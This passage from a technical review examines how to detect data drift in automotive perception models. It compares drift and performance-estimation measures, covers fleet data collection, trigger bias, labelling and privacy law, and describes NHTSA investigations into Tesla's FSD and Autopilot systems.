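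The correlation could even arise from sampling alone, because chance differences are largest for small, varied classes, which are also hard to learn. A rare class would then have a large distance and low accuracy at release, and a monitor with the same threshold for all classes would immediately raise an alarm for it. The paper plots the relationship but gives no correlation coefficient, and it leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. A coefficient would depend heavily on the barrier class, which lies far from the other 22.

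The researchers could have produced real drift with a small change, by training the classifier on one city in the dataset and testing it on the other. They could then have checked whether the distance for each class rose along with its errors.

### Which measures predict the loss

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of drift measures on driving data. They divided OpenLane into segments of about 200 consecutive frames and estimated the lane detector's F1 score on each segment without using its labels. One measure was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which fits a Gaussian to each of two sets of embeddings and combines the distance between their means with the difference between their covariances. A regression fitted to labelled segments from the training conditions then converted the FID into an estimated F1 score. The other measures used the detector's outputs.

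| Measure | Average error in F1 | Rank correlation with the true F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.130 | 0.669 |
| Confidence plus a correction learned before release | 0.176 | 0.669 |
| Share of lanes above a confidence threshold | 0.183 | 0.635 |
| Distance between embeddings (FID) | 0.168 | 0.628 |
| Energy score, calculated from the detector's raw outputs | 0.213 | 0.559 |
| LanePerf | 0.117 | 0.727 |

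The embedding distance ranked the segments almost as well as the detector's confidence did, but it estimated the score less accurately. Uncorrected confidence outperformed both corrected versions. Wu and colleagues suspect that the corrections fit the training conditions too closely to work well in others. All the measures performed poorly in car parks, where the rank correlation of the embedding distance fell to 0.333.

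LanePerf, the researchers' own method, is a small network trained to predict the F1 score from the detector's internal description of each lane and a CLIP embedding of the whole image. The image embedding helps most when the detector reports no lanes. Average confidence is then undefined, and the researchers set the estimate to zero even if the road has no markings and the detector is right.

Even LanePerf's average error of 0.117 is almost as large as the 0.14 that the detector lost between clear weather and rain. Averaging over thousands of segments would reduce the random part of the error but would not remove a bias that affects all rainy segments alike.

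Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, argue that distances between images cannot capture the effects of object size, overlap and cluttered backgrounds on object detection. Most detectors propose many overlapping boxes for each object, keep the most confident one and delete the rest. The paper's method compares the kept box with the deleted boxes around it. If they all have high confidence, the detection is usually correct. If the kept box has low confidence and the deleted boxes are in almost exactly the same place, the detector has probably mistaken something else for an object.

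A linear regression, fitted to artificially altered copies of nine real datasets, estimated mAP from these two signals on a tenth, unaltered dataset. Across ten vehicle datasets, including KITTI, BDD and Cityscapes, the typical error was 4.6 points of mAP, compared with 6.9 to 9.3 points for five rival methods. For pedestrians, the error was 3.6 points, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for the rivals.

The method's error depended heavily on how the researchers altered the images used to fit it. For vehicles, the error was 3.5 points after fitting on an older set of edits to sharpness, colour and rotation, and 5.7 after fitting on simulated noise, blur, fog and snow, which they consider realistic. All the rival methods also did worse with the simulated damage. Artificial weather may give a misleading scale for converting a monitoring signal into accuracy on real roads, even if it ranks models well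 by robustness, as earlier work found.

Studies disagree on how far to trust a model's confidence. In *Defensive Perception*, a study from the supplier ZF, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) rotated handwritten digits until a classifier had lost over 90% of its performance, but its confidence fell by only 14%. Confidence may have done better in lane detection because rain on a road is a far less extreme change than turning a digit by 90 degrees. It may be adequate for moderate shifts and useless for large ones.

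Vogt and colleagues instead ran a segmentation model five times on each image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the pixel labels varied. For models trained on BDD images from daytime or clear weather, the rank correlation between this variation and the true error was 0.77 at night, 0.68 at dawn, 0.71 in rain and 0.66 in snow. It was 0.68 and 0.74 on images like those in training, so the variation can be used to identify difficult images about equally well with or without a shift.

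Rahman and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the detector's internal features, which of five mAP bands each window of ten frames falls in. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, the network predicted the wrong band for 18% to 35% of the windows. They trained this network on a dataset that had not been used to train the detector, because a detector's errors on its own training data are a poor guide to its errors on other data. A manufacturer that copies the method therefore has to reserve labelled recordings for training the monitor.

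*Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) tested how well FID, MMD and a related distance predict how useful a set of images is for training a detector. The distances ranked the sets wrongly when their scenes differed in composition, such as the number and size of the objects. When the composition was the same, the differences in appearance that affected mAP were so subtle that a global distance averaged them away. The paper's goal was to choose synthetic training images, but a fleet comparison that uses the same distances has the same weaknesses.

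*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based estimates of radar detectors' error rates were too low. It proposes a more accurate method that measures how far the detector's outputs have moved from the distribution of the training labels. This method may miss systematic class swaps that leave the overall class proportions unchanged, such as when a perception model mistakes some cyclists for pedestrians and an equal number of pedestrians for cyclists.

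### What else differs between two datasets

All of these comparisons involve real shifts, and the labels make it possible to measure their effect. But datasets from different projects differ in more than the roads they cover.

The datasets also differ in image format. In Löhdefink's experiment, the Cityscapes images had 512 × 1,024 pixels, the BDD images 720 × 1,280 and the KITTI images 375 × 1,242, a much wider shape. KITTI had the largest distance in both halves of the experiment but not the largest loss, and its unusual format may be part of the reason. A manufacturer that compares its own development recordings with data from the same cameras would see smaller distances, so a threshold taken from public datasets is probably too high for it.

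Labelling rules also differ between datasets. Wu and colleagues first planned to compare separate lane datasets but gave up because the annotation styles were too different for a consistent comparison. If one project labels the edge of the road as a lane and another doesn't, a detector trained on the first will appear to make errors on the second even if it handles every road equally well. Part of the performance loss in any comparison between datasets may come from such differences, which a label-free measure should not reflect.

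The choice of what to record also affects the data. In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz calculated that a car at 130 km/h needs at least 93 metres to stop, excluding reaction time, and counted the labelled vehicles at or beyond that distance in six public datasets. nuScenes had 2,464, the dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft had 1,574, Audi's had four, and KITTI, Waymo and the Chinese dataset ONCE had none. Comparing two of these datasets can therefore reveal very little about drift at the distances where early detection matters most on a motorway. KITTI also contributes only 200 images to Löhdefink's experiment, all from one city and its surroundings.

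No public dataset is a random sample of customers' driving, much of which repeats the same few commuting routes. Going from Cityscapes to BDD also changes all the data at once, whereas a fleet's data usually changes gradually, as when sales in a new country rise from 1% to 5% of all cars. Researchers could imitate a gradual change by replacing 1%, 5% and then 20% of one dataset with images from another and noting when each measure responds. A manufacturer with its own labelled recordings could also leave one country out of the training set, which would give it a real shift in roads and traffic while keeping the cameras and labelling rules the same.

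## What engineers and the law say about collecting data from vehicles

The main difficulty in comparing a manufacturer's development recordings with data from its own cars is getting a representative sample of field data. Cars produce far more data than they can send, and privacy and export laws limit what the manufacturer may do with the data it receives.

### From the sensor to the server

*PRICAR* (Pesé, Schauer and colleagues), a proposal for sharing vehicle data safely with outside apps, cites a figure of 25 gigabytes per vehicle per hour. That is far too little to include uncompressed video. A two-megapixel colour camera running at 30 frames a second produces about 650 gigabytes an hour, and a car with eight such cameras would produce more than five terabytes an hour.

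Even 25 gigabytes an hour is too much to send. Over a mobile connection that uploads ten megabits a second, the data from one hour of driving would take about five and a half hours to transmit. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, the manufacturer would receive 2.5 million gigabytes daily.

A car can instead keep its latest recordings in a buffer, a section of memory where new data continually overwrites old data. When an upload trigger fires, the car copies the buffer to permanent storage, so the saved clip includes the seconds before the event. It sends the clip once it has a good connection. Thirty seconds of raw video from eight cameras would fill 43 gigabytes, so the car usually has to compress the video before buffering it.

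Abbaspour and colleagues describe compression as a way to cut the cost of storing camera and lidar data. Compression can also distort a drift comparison. Test vehicles can carry large disks and record at high quality, while customers' cars have to send small files, so the distance between the two datasets partly reflects the difference in compression. Engineers can remove most of this effect by compressing the development recordings with the settings used in customers' cars before comparing the datasets. They also need to rule out faults in the data pipeline, which can raise a drift measure too. Naveed and colleagues list wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the problems that degrade models in use.

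Manufacturers mostly collect data to improve their models, not to measure drift. Abbaspour and colleagues describe collection as an optimisation problem, in which the company tries to cover all the required conditions at the lowest cost for driving, storage, labelling and training. Good solutions leave out most ordinary driving, which a drift comparison needs.

### Upload triggers and silent models

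*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) sorts upload triggers by the information they use. A rule-based trigger applies a threshold to a raw signal, as a crash recorder does. A semantic trigger responds to the content of a scene, for example when an image matches a text description. An error-based trigger fires when observed behaviour differs from expected behaviour. A dataset-specific trigger scores each moment against the data already collected, so that the car can save scenes that are rare in the dataset.

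Shadow mode is an error-based method. A new model runs in customers' cars without controlling them, and the car saves moments when the model's output disagrees with what the driver or the current system does. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports second-hand that Tesla trains a model on an initial dataset, deploys it in shadow mode, labels the recordings automatically, retrains and tests the model, and then deploys it in shadow mode again.

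Shadow mode misses errors that do not affect driving. If the silent model overlooks a pedestrian on the pavement and neither the model nor the driver would have braked, the car saves no data. It also saves none when both models make the same mistake. However, if engineers use the rate of disagreement to measure drift, a car can count disagreements over all its driving, not only in the clips it sends.

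Engineers can also change what the fleet collects. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people at twelve organisations working on automated driving. Companies in the study adjust cars' collection settings remotely to capture chosen scenarios, such as vehicles overtaking in tunnels. After such a change, tunnels become more common in the uploads even if people drive through them no more often.

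Reis and colleagues propose that the car itself decide what to collect. It would estimate what the dataset already contains and save a moment only if it brings the dataset closer to a target. Their paper is conceptual and reports no results from a fleet. The scheme might produce a better training set, but it would also hide drift. Suppose the target is equal numbers of day and night frames, and the cars save every night frame and just enough day frames to match. If night makes up 20% of driving, they save a quarter of the day frames. If night rises to 40%, they save two thirds. The uploads are half night in both cases, and only the share of rejected day frames reveals the change, so the cars would have to report that share too.

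### Correcting for trigger bias

Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, and the triggers upload half of all foggy frames and 1% of the rest. The table shows the counts for 100,000 frames.

| Frames | On the road | Chance of upload | Uploaded | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Other | 99,000 | 1% | 990 | 100 | 99,000 |

Fog makes up about 34% of the uploads. If the reference set contains 1% fog, the same share as on the roads, the PSI between the reference set and the uploads is 1.27, about five times the usual upper threshold, although nothing has changed. If engineers then halve the fog trigger's upload rate, fog drops to 20% of the uploads even though the weather is the same.

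One remedy is for cars to upload a small random sample regardless of the triggers, and for engineers to use only that sample in the comparison. At 25 gigabytes an hour, one frame in a thousand adds about 25 megabytes an hour. But a random sample contains few rare events. Among 100,000 random frames, about 1,000 would show fog, but only ten would show lost cargo if it appears in 0.01% of frames. The sample also consists mostly of ordinary driving, which is of little use for training, so a team that pays for uploads from its training budget has little reason to collect it.

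Weighting uses the frames that the triggers have already selected. Each frame gets a weight of one divided by its chance of upload, as in the last two columns of the table, which brings the weighted share of fog back to 1%. The weight depends on the rule the car applied, not on the actual weather. If the car mistakes a foggy frame for a clear one, it uploads it with a 1% chance, so a weight of 100 is correct. A poor fog detector therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

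Weighting reduces precision somewhat because the heavily weighted frames dominate the result. The 1,490 uploaded frames estimate a general average about as precisely as 1,010 random frames would, according to the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². The cars also have to record which triggers were active for each frame and how likely each was to fire. Weighting cannot recover moments that had no chance of upload, such as ordinary driving when a car saves only hard braking. A small random sample solves this problem too, because it gives every frame some chance of upload.

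For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, nine of whom worked on automotive and other safety-critical AI. A product owner in fleet analytics said that the most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so their data is missing. A team with data on 10,000 crashes may believe it understands crashes but lack the most important 10%, which the product owner estimated account for 95% of fatal accidents. Tesla's crash data also has gaps.

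Field data also leaves out owners who refuse to share it. If half of all driving is rural, and 60% of urban owners but only 30% of rural owners agree to share, rural driving makes up a third of the uploads. The manufacturer can correct for this if it knows how many of its cars are in each area, but not for differences, such as driving speed, between owners in the same area who agree and those who refuse.

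### Labels that arrive later

The manufacturer can produce some of the missing labels after the drive with an offline labelling model, which can use much more computing power than a car carries and processes the whole clip, including what happened next. If a van hides a pedestrian for two seconds, the offline model can detect the pedestrian when they reappear and trace their position backwards. Abbaspour and colleagues describe offline models that label objects and lanes in three dimensions, as well as traffic lights, signs and free space.

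An offline model can only reveal errors that it doesn't share with the car's model. Suppose the car's model misses 10% of cyclists and the offline model misses 4%, all of which the car's model also misses. Of 100 cyclists, the offline model labels 96. The car's model misses six of those, so the measured miss rate is 6.3% instead of 10%. Now suppose sleet raises the two miss rates to 15% and 10%, again with complete overlap. The offline model labels 90 cyclists and the car's model misses five of them, so the measured rate falls to 5.6% even though the car has become worse at detecting cyclists.

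One engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that the team runs a trained model over all its labelled data and treats an unusually high loss as a sign that a label is wrong. This finds errors at a scale that human reviewers could not match, but the model learned from similar labels, so it is likely to miss mistakes that are common in them. The method is weaker still on field data, where a high loss can also mean that the label is right and the scene is new to the model.

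Drivers also provide labels when they brake or steer against the system. These corrections cost nothing to collect, but they do not identify the error. The driver may have seen a pedestrian that the model missed, disliked a manoeuvre that was correct but late, or decided to stop for an unrelated reason. A data scientist told Sandhaus and colleagues that raw recordings contain no labels for failed takeovers or their causes, so analysts have to define these for every analysis. Drivers make mistakes too, and one of Gopinath's interviewees said that teams have to judge whether recorded human driving was good enough to learn from.

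Other sensors can provide more independent evidence. Radar can detect a car that a camera missed in low sun, because glare does not affect radar. But radar cannot read a traffic sign, and dense fog weakens both cameras and lidar. Many customers' cars have no lidar. Abbaspour and colleagues mention that the American manufacturer Rivian uses lidar data from customers' vehicles to develop its models.

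Human labelling is the best check on all these methods, but it is expensive. Interviewees in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) agreed that its cost rises linearly with the amount of data and exponentially with the quality of the labels. One company in the Sandhaus study first outsourced its labelling, then built an in-house organisation of 600 to 700 people, all in the United States.

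Heyn and colleagues use a limit of 20 seconds per image as an example of the time pressure on annotators. At that speed, labeling a million training images takes about 5,600 hours. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 7.3% to 9.3% requires about 1,100 labeled pedestrians. If one image in five contains a pedestrian, the team has to label about 5,500 images from separate drives, which takes 31 hours. Labels used as safety evidence probably need more than 20 seconds per image, but even at five minutes per image the work would take about 460 hours.

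When engineers compare error rates over time, consistent labels matter more than precise ones. An interviewee in the same study described hundreds of annotators who interpreted one specification differently, so the same type of object got different classes in different images. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than boxes drawn two pixels off. If the rule for labelling scooter riders changes between the development data and the field data, the model's measured error changes even if its behaviour does not. Engineers can test for this by mixing old development images into the annotators' current work and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

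### What engineers report about specifications and ownership

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg have produced much of the interview evidence on these problems. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 people from three manufacturers, a supplier and a labelling company. They then presented the findings to 25 people from industry, who voted on which problems mattered most. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, 2023) also reports seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies. These appear to be the same interviews, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence.

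For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) carried out ten further interviews at companies in the automotive, telecommunications and related industries. Six interviewees said that requirements for the variety or completeness of training data were missing. One asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another had been told to collect data in varying weather and did not know what that meant.

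Without such requirements, engineers can calculate how far the field data has moved from the development data, but not whether the development data contained enough night driving in the first place. The group interviews showed that the ODD is often not fully known at the start of a project, and that engineers discover its limits as they develop and test the system. A reference set chosen early may therefore describe a different ODD from the one in which the car is eventually sold.

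In the ten interviews, five interviewees reported difficulty choosing metrics or limits for on-board monitors. One stressed that a monitor must use very little of the car's memory and computing power, and reported that a second check on the model's output reduced the share of true detections. An offline comparison affects the driving system only through the work of selecting and saving data.

Several companies may be involved between the recording and the finished car. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study on labelling requirements, included participants from a second-tier supplier that labels data, a first-tier supplier of safety software and a car manufacturer. The manufacturer may therefore have access to the field data while its supplier keeps the training data and the details of the model. One engineer in the ten interviews explained the lack of insight into a supplier's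 network: "Why is it a black box? That's not our choice." In the group interviews, another said that manufacturers usually see a supplier's internal work only at joint on-site reviews, because it is the supplier's intellectual property.

In this situation neither company can carry out the comparison alone. A contract could require the supplier to deliver a statistical summary of the training data, or a fixed network that the manufacturer can run on its own recordings to produce embeddings. The workshop votes on business relationships suggest that engineers want something of this kind, but only 46 votes were cast. About ten (22%) went to tools and about nine (20%) to transparency.

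Ownership can also be unclear within one company. Gopinath and colleagues held their interviews between April and June 2026 and found that teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but nobody was responsible for the chain connecting them. A fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct. The team that detects a change in the data may therefore have no authority over the trigger, software update or supplier that caused it. The researchers in all these studies recruited participants partly through their own contacts, so the interviews are good evidence that these problems exist but cannot show how common the problems are.

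Companies have strong reasons not to publish what they find. Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees feared that shared safety data would reveal how a company defines danger and builds its models, where those models fail, and who might be liable. A numerical comparison between fleet data and development data could reveal some of the same things. Khademi and colleagues describe this comparison in their Ford paper, but their experiment used no data from Ford's customers.

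Abbaspour and colleagues compile published figures on fleets, all of which are mileages. They report that Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles so that it can replay that driving in simulation. These mileages measure how much field data the companies could compare with their development data, but not how much the two differ.

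### Legal limits on collecting and moving data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings that can identify a person, for example through a face, a number plate or a record of where a car has been. Pesé and colleagues classify car manufacturers as data controllers, the parties that decide how and why to use the data and so carry most of the responsibility. A controller must have a specific purpose for collecting data, collect only what that purpose requires, and keep it no longer than necessary. The last rule is hard to reconcile with drift monitoring, which needs the reference set for as long as the cars are on the road. An owner can consent to data collection, but a pedestrian filmed by a passing car has no practical way to do so. The manufacturer therefore needs another legal basis for collecting pedestrians' data, such as a legitimate interest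 that their rights do not override.

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives users of connected products, including cars, the right to obtain the data that their use generates and to have it passed to another company. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the car only under a contract with the user, so it needs the user's agreement even for anonymous statistics on brightness or road type.

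China's provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, are more specific about cameras. They favour processing data inside the car and collecting none by default. If a company films people outside the car for safety reasons and cannot get their consent, it must anonymise the images before they leave the vehicle, by deleting pictures that identify people or obscuring features such as faces. Video from outside the car that contains faces or number plates counts as "important data". Companies must store this data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad.

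The United States has no general federal privacy law. Pesé and colleagues contrast Europe's emphasis on prior consent with California's law, which lets consumers opt out of the sale or disclosure of their data. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a federal agency, finalised an order against General Motors over the sale of drivers' location and driving data. The order requires the company to get consent before collecting most data from connected vehicles.

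Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted the transfer of large amounts of sensitive personal data to China and several other countries. The rule covers precise location data from more than 1,000 American devices. A manufacturer with cars in both China and the United States faces restrictions on moving data in both directions, and may be unable to combine all its recordings in one place.

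Engineers do not necessarily see privacy as the main obstacle. Most participants in the Sandhaus study already blurred faces, and they considered privacy manageable and sometimes an excuse for not sharing data. Those interviews took place in 2023, before the Data Act and the American transfer rule applied, and concerned sharing with outsiders. Gopinath's automotive interviewees in 2026 still prioritized calibration and representativeness over the GDPR.

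### How privacy measures change the comparison

If faces are blurred in the field images but not in the development images, a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart can do so by detecting blurred patches. The effect may be small for whole street scenes, but it can be large for cropped images of pedestrians. Engineers can reduce it by running the same blurring software on the development data. Some effect will remain, because the software has to detect a face before it can blur it, and it probably misses more faces in dark or grainy images. The amount of blurring then depends on the light and the camera, which the comparison is supposed to measure.

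Deleting images causes a more serious distortion. Suppose 10% of frames show an identifiable person and the software deletes 80% of those frames. Of every 1,000 frames, 20 with identifiable people and 900 others remain, so the share with identifiable people falls from 10% to 2.2%. This looks like a label shift, with far fewer pedestrians near the car, and the deleted images are the ones that matter most for safety. The cars could correct for the apparent shift by reporting how many frames they deleted, without sending any images.

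Limits on storage also affect the reference set. After a model update, engineers cannot recompute the old embeddings with the new network if they have deleted the images. Pesé and colleagues found that retention periods vary between manufacturers and that Honda promises to keep data for up to five years. Many cars stay on the road longer than that. A manufacturer can keep the old network running alongside the new one, solely to produce embeddings that can be compared with the old ones.

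Deleting a recording from the dataset also does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. One of Gopinath's interviewees illustrated this with a line fitted to a set of points. After one person's point is deleted, the old line still predicts that person's value. As people exercise their right to deletion, the reference set for drift monitoring shrinks and may no longer match the data the model learned from.

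Where the law requires field data to be stored in its region, engineers can send summary figures from the development data there for comparison. The only development figures needed to calculate PSI are the shares of the data in each bin, so a team in China can compare local recordings with a short list of numbers from Europe and report the result. Only people authorised to access the local data can examine an unusual image. Regional teams therefore need the same software, bins and labelling rules, or differences in their methods will look like differences between the countries' data.

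### Sending summaries instead of recordings

Cars can also calculate summaries on board and send those. The table gives approximate sizes for one hour of driving, assuming embeddings of 512 four-byte numbers.

| What the car sends | Size per hour | What the manufacturer loses |
|---|---|---|
| All data at the rate that Pesé and colleagues cite | 25 GB | Nothing |
| One embedding per second | 7 MB | The images, and with them the chance to label |
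| Average and covariance of the embeddings | 0.5 MB | Individual frames and small groups of unusual ones |
| Histograms of 100 features with ten bins each | 4 kB | Combinations of features |

A histogram can include every frame the car records, so it avoids trigger bias. If the car sends one histogram per drive, engineers can also treat the drive as the unit of analysis. But engineers have to choose the features and bins in advance. Separate histograms for light and weather would not show whether rain fell mostly at night, and a car with no bin for scooters would not count them. Histograms of detected objects also include the perception model's mistakes.

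Embeddings keep more information and can reveal a kind of scene for which nobody defined a bin, but only if the network that produces them responds to the difference. Using the detector's own internal features takes almost no extra computation, but comparing data across model updates requires a separate fixed network, which uses some of the car's computing power.

Averages and covariances are easy to combine across cars. Each car sends its frame count, the sum of its embeddings and the sum of their outer products, and the server adds up the totals. This gives exactly the same average and covariance as pooling all the embeddings, which is enough to calculate the Fréchet distance. The maximum mean discrepancy with its usual kernel compares embeddings in pairs, so it needs either the individual embeddings or an approximation. Averaging also hides small groups, so a fault in one camera batch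 that affects 1% of the cars may barely change the total. The cars should therefore also report their camera batch and software version, and the server should keep separate totals for each.

These summaries are not automatically anonymous. Pesé and colleagues describe attacks that infer a car's location from its speed or steering angle alone, and note that an app can calculate speed from the engine speed and gear. A record of such signals over time can therefore reveal a route even if it contains no coordinates. A histogram of speeds discards the order of the values, which makes the route much harder to infer. Embeddings are riskier than histograms because they can retain enough detail to reconstruct part of the image.

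With secure aggregation, a form of encryption, the server learns only the total over many cars. Adding random noise to each car's numbers protects individuals further but can hide rare events. If each of 100,000 cars adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to its count of lost cargo, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 450, so an increase of 100 sightings across the fleet would be undetectable. Adding the noise once, to the total, avoids most of this loss but requires owners to trust whoever calculates the total.

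Similar methods could let companies cooperate without exchanging recordings. One of Sandhaus's interviewees described work on federated learning, where several organisations improve a common model on their own data and share only the model. Companies could pool drift statistics in the same way, for example to see whether cars from several manufacturers encounter a new type of vehicle in the same month. They would first have to agree on common features and bins, which the engineers in these studies often lack even within a single project.

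## Safety investigations of vehicles on the road

Manufacturers publish almost nothing about drift in their own fleets, so the most detailed public accounts of driving software failing on real roads come from safety regulators. In the United States, the regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its defect investigators begin with a preliminary evaluation, in which they gather crash reports and question the manufacturer. If they still suspect a defect, they open an engineering analysis, which is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The investigators are looking for defects, so an engineer using their files to study drift has to determine separately whether the data had changed.

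### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. This on-board monitor, called "degradation detection", has the same purpose as Aher's camera health score.

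A fatal crash occurred on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles, based on four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026, the agency replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002. By then the investigation included nine crashes, one of them fatal, and covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

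In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing file of the first stage, NHTSA concludes that Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. In the opening file of the second stage, NHTSA extends its doubts to the updated version of the software and adds six more recent incidents for analysis. The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

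The documented change was in the cars, which no longer used a sensor that might have helped in some poor-visibility conditions. The files do not show drift in the inputs. Low sun and fog were on the roads long before 2021, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common.

Several explanations fit the record. Tesla's development data may have contained too few examples of glare and dust. The cameras may not capture enough light from the car ahead, in which case more examples would improve only the warning. Or Tesla may have set the warning threshold high to avoid annoying drivers with false alarms. Comparing the development data with field data could reveal a shortage of examples, but it would reveal little about the threshold.

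### Why Tesla could not search its own crashes uniformly

Tesla analysed the nine crashes afterwards and estimated that the update might have affected three of them if it had been installed, which does not mean it would have prevented them. Nine crashes are a poor sample for estimating how much an update helps. Even if they were a random draw from all such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 70%. By Tesla's account, the update would probably have made no difference to most of the crashes that NHTSA had identified.

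Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. The public files do not specify the limitations, but they are relevant to drift monitoring because a drift comparison needs much the same records as a crash search. Engineers need to know which software was running, whether the system was engaged and what the visibility was, with labels defined the same way every month.

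The software's degradation detection would be a bad source for the visibility label. Suppose low sun dazzles the cameras during 2% of driving and the software detects a third of those moments. A fleet count based on its warnings would put glare at about 0.7%. If engineers used the same software to count glare in the development data, both figures would be too low by a similar factor, and the comparison could look reassuring. An upload trigger tied to the warning would also discard the glare that the software missed.

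Engineers can work around this limitation with data from sources other than the camera. A recording's time, place and heading are enough to calculate whether the sun was low in front of the car. Engineers could then take drives that ended without incident and compare how often the system loses a tracked vehicle under a low sun and during the rest of the day. Neither file shows whether Tesla had made this comparison before the fatal crash, or what the result would have been.

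### The fleet data that NHTSA requested

Several of the 24 requests in the July letter concern data that a drift analysis would use. They cover two pieces of warning software, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

| Requested from Tesla | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and vehicle model | Crashes per mile with FSD engaged | How many of those miles had glare, fog or dust |
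| Size of the training, validation and test sets, with the number of fog, glare and dust examples | Whether these conditions were scarce in development | How common they are on the road |
| Correct and false alarms, missed cases and alarm thresholds | How often the warning fails on Tesla's own data | Whether that data resembles customers' driving |
| Time from the first obstruction of the view to recognition, alert and disengagement | Whether a driver had time to react | How often this happens without a crash |

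Complete answers to these questions would give the agency the composition of the development data. It still could not calculate a PSI, because it did not ask for the share of fog, glare and dust in ordinary field driving. Another request covers all analyses related to the suspected defect, including planned ones, so Tesla would have to hand over any fleet comparison it had made.

Other requests are relevant to the choice of threshold. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asks what changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused any loss in true detections. It also requests all material related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that is not public and that NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of a camera-only system.

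Tesla is more confident in public than in its answers to the agency. In its letter, the agency quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks whether this and similar statements are accurate. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. Tesla also states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

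In one of the quoted posts, Tesla wrote that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, about 200 million miles a day, and concluded that FSD can react safely to strange scenarios, however rare. The mileage alone does not support that conclusion, because a rare scene helps the model only if a car saves it, a person or program labels it correctly, and the next version learns from it. Tesla's difficulty in searching its own crashes is evidence that at least one of these steps did not work reliably.

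Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December there were no public reports of a reply, a recall or a closure.

### The Autopilot investigation

An earlier and much larger investigation concerned Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. NHTSA opened it in August 2021 because Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly struck stationary emergency vehicles (NHTSA, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. The closing file lists 467 crashes, 54 injuries and 14 deaths. Only 12 of those crashes appear in the complaints that vehicle owners sent to NHTSA, so complaints alone would have revealed only a small fraction of the problem.

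In its recall filing, 23V838, Tesla concluded that Autopilot's controls may in certain circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. NHTSA linked these weak controls to inattentive drivers and avoidable crashes. A police car parked across a lane at night is an unusual sight, so a perception team could reasonably suspect a gap in the development data. But comparing road images would not have detected the weak controls, because such images don't show the driver. After the recall, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether it had worked.

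In EA22002, investigators reviewed 956 crashes, and about half lacked sufficient data, were another vehicle's fault or did not involve Autopilot (The Washington Times, 2024). NHTSA found that Tesla's automatic crash data came mostly from crashes that deployed an airbag or a similar device, and that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-recorded crashes. Most less violent collisions therefore went undetected unless somebody reported them.

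At the other end of the severity scale, a crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), he and Senator Blumenthal say this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Both senators are critics of Tesla, but they cite the company's own safety report, in which Tesla acknowledges that poor mobile coverage or damaged communication hardware can prevent it from capturing an event. Gopinath's interviewee in fleet analytics described the same loss. Any comparison that takes its field data from crash uploads has both gaps.

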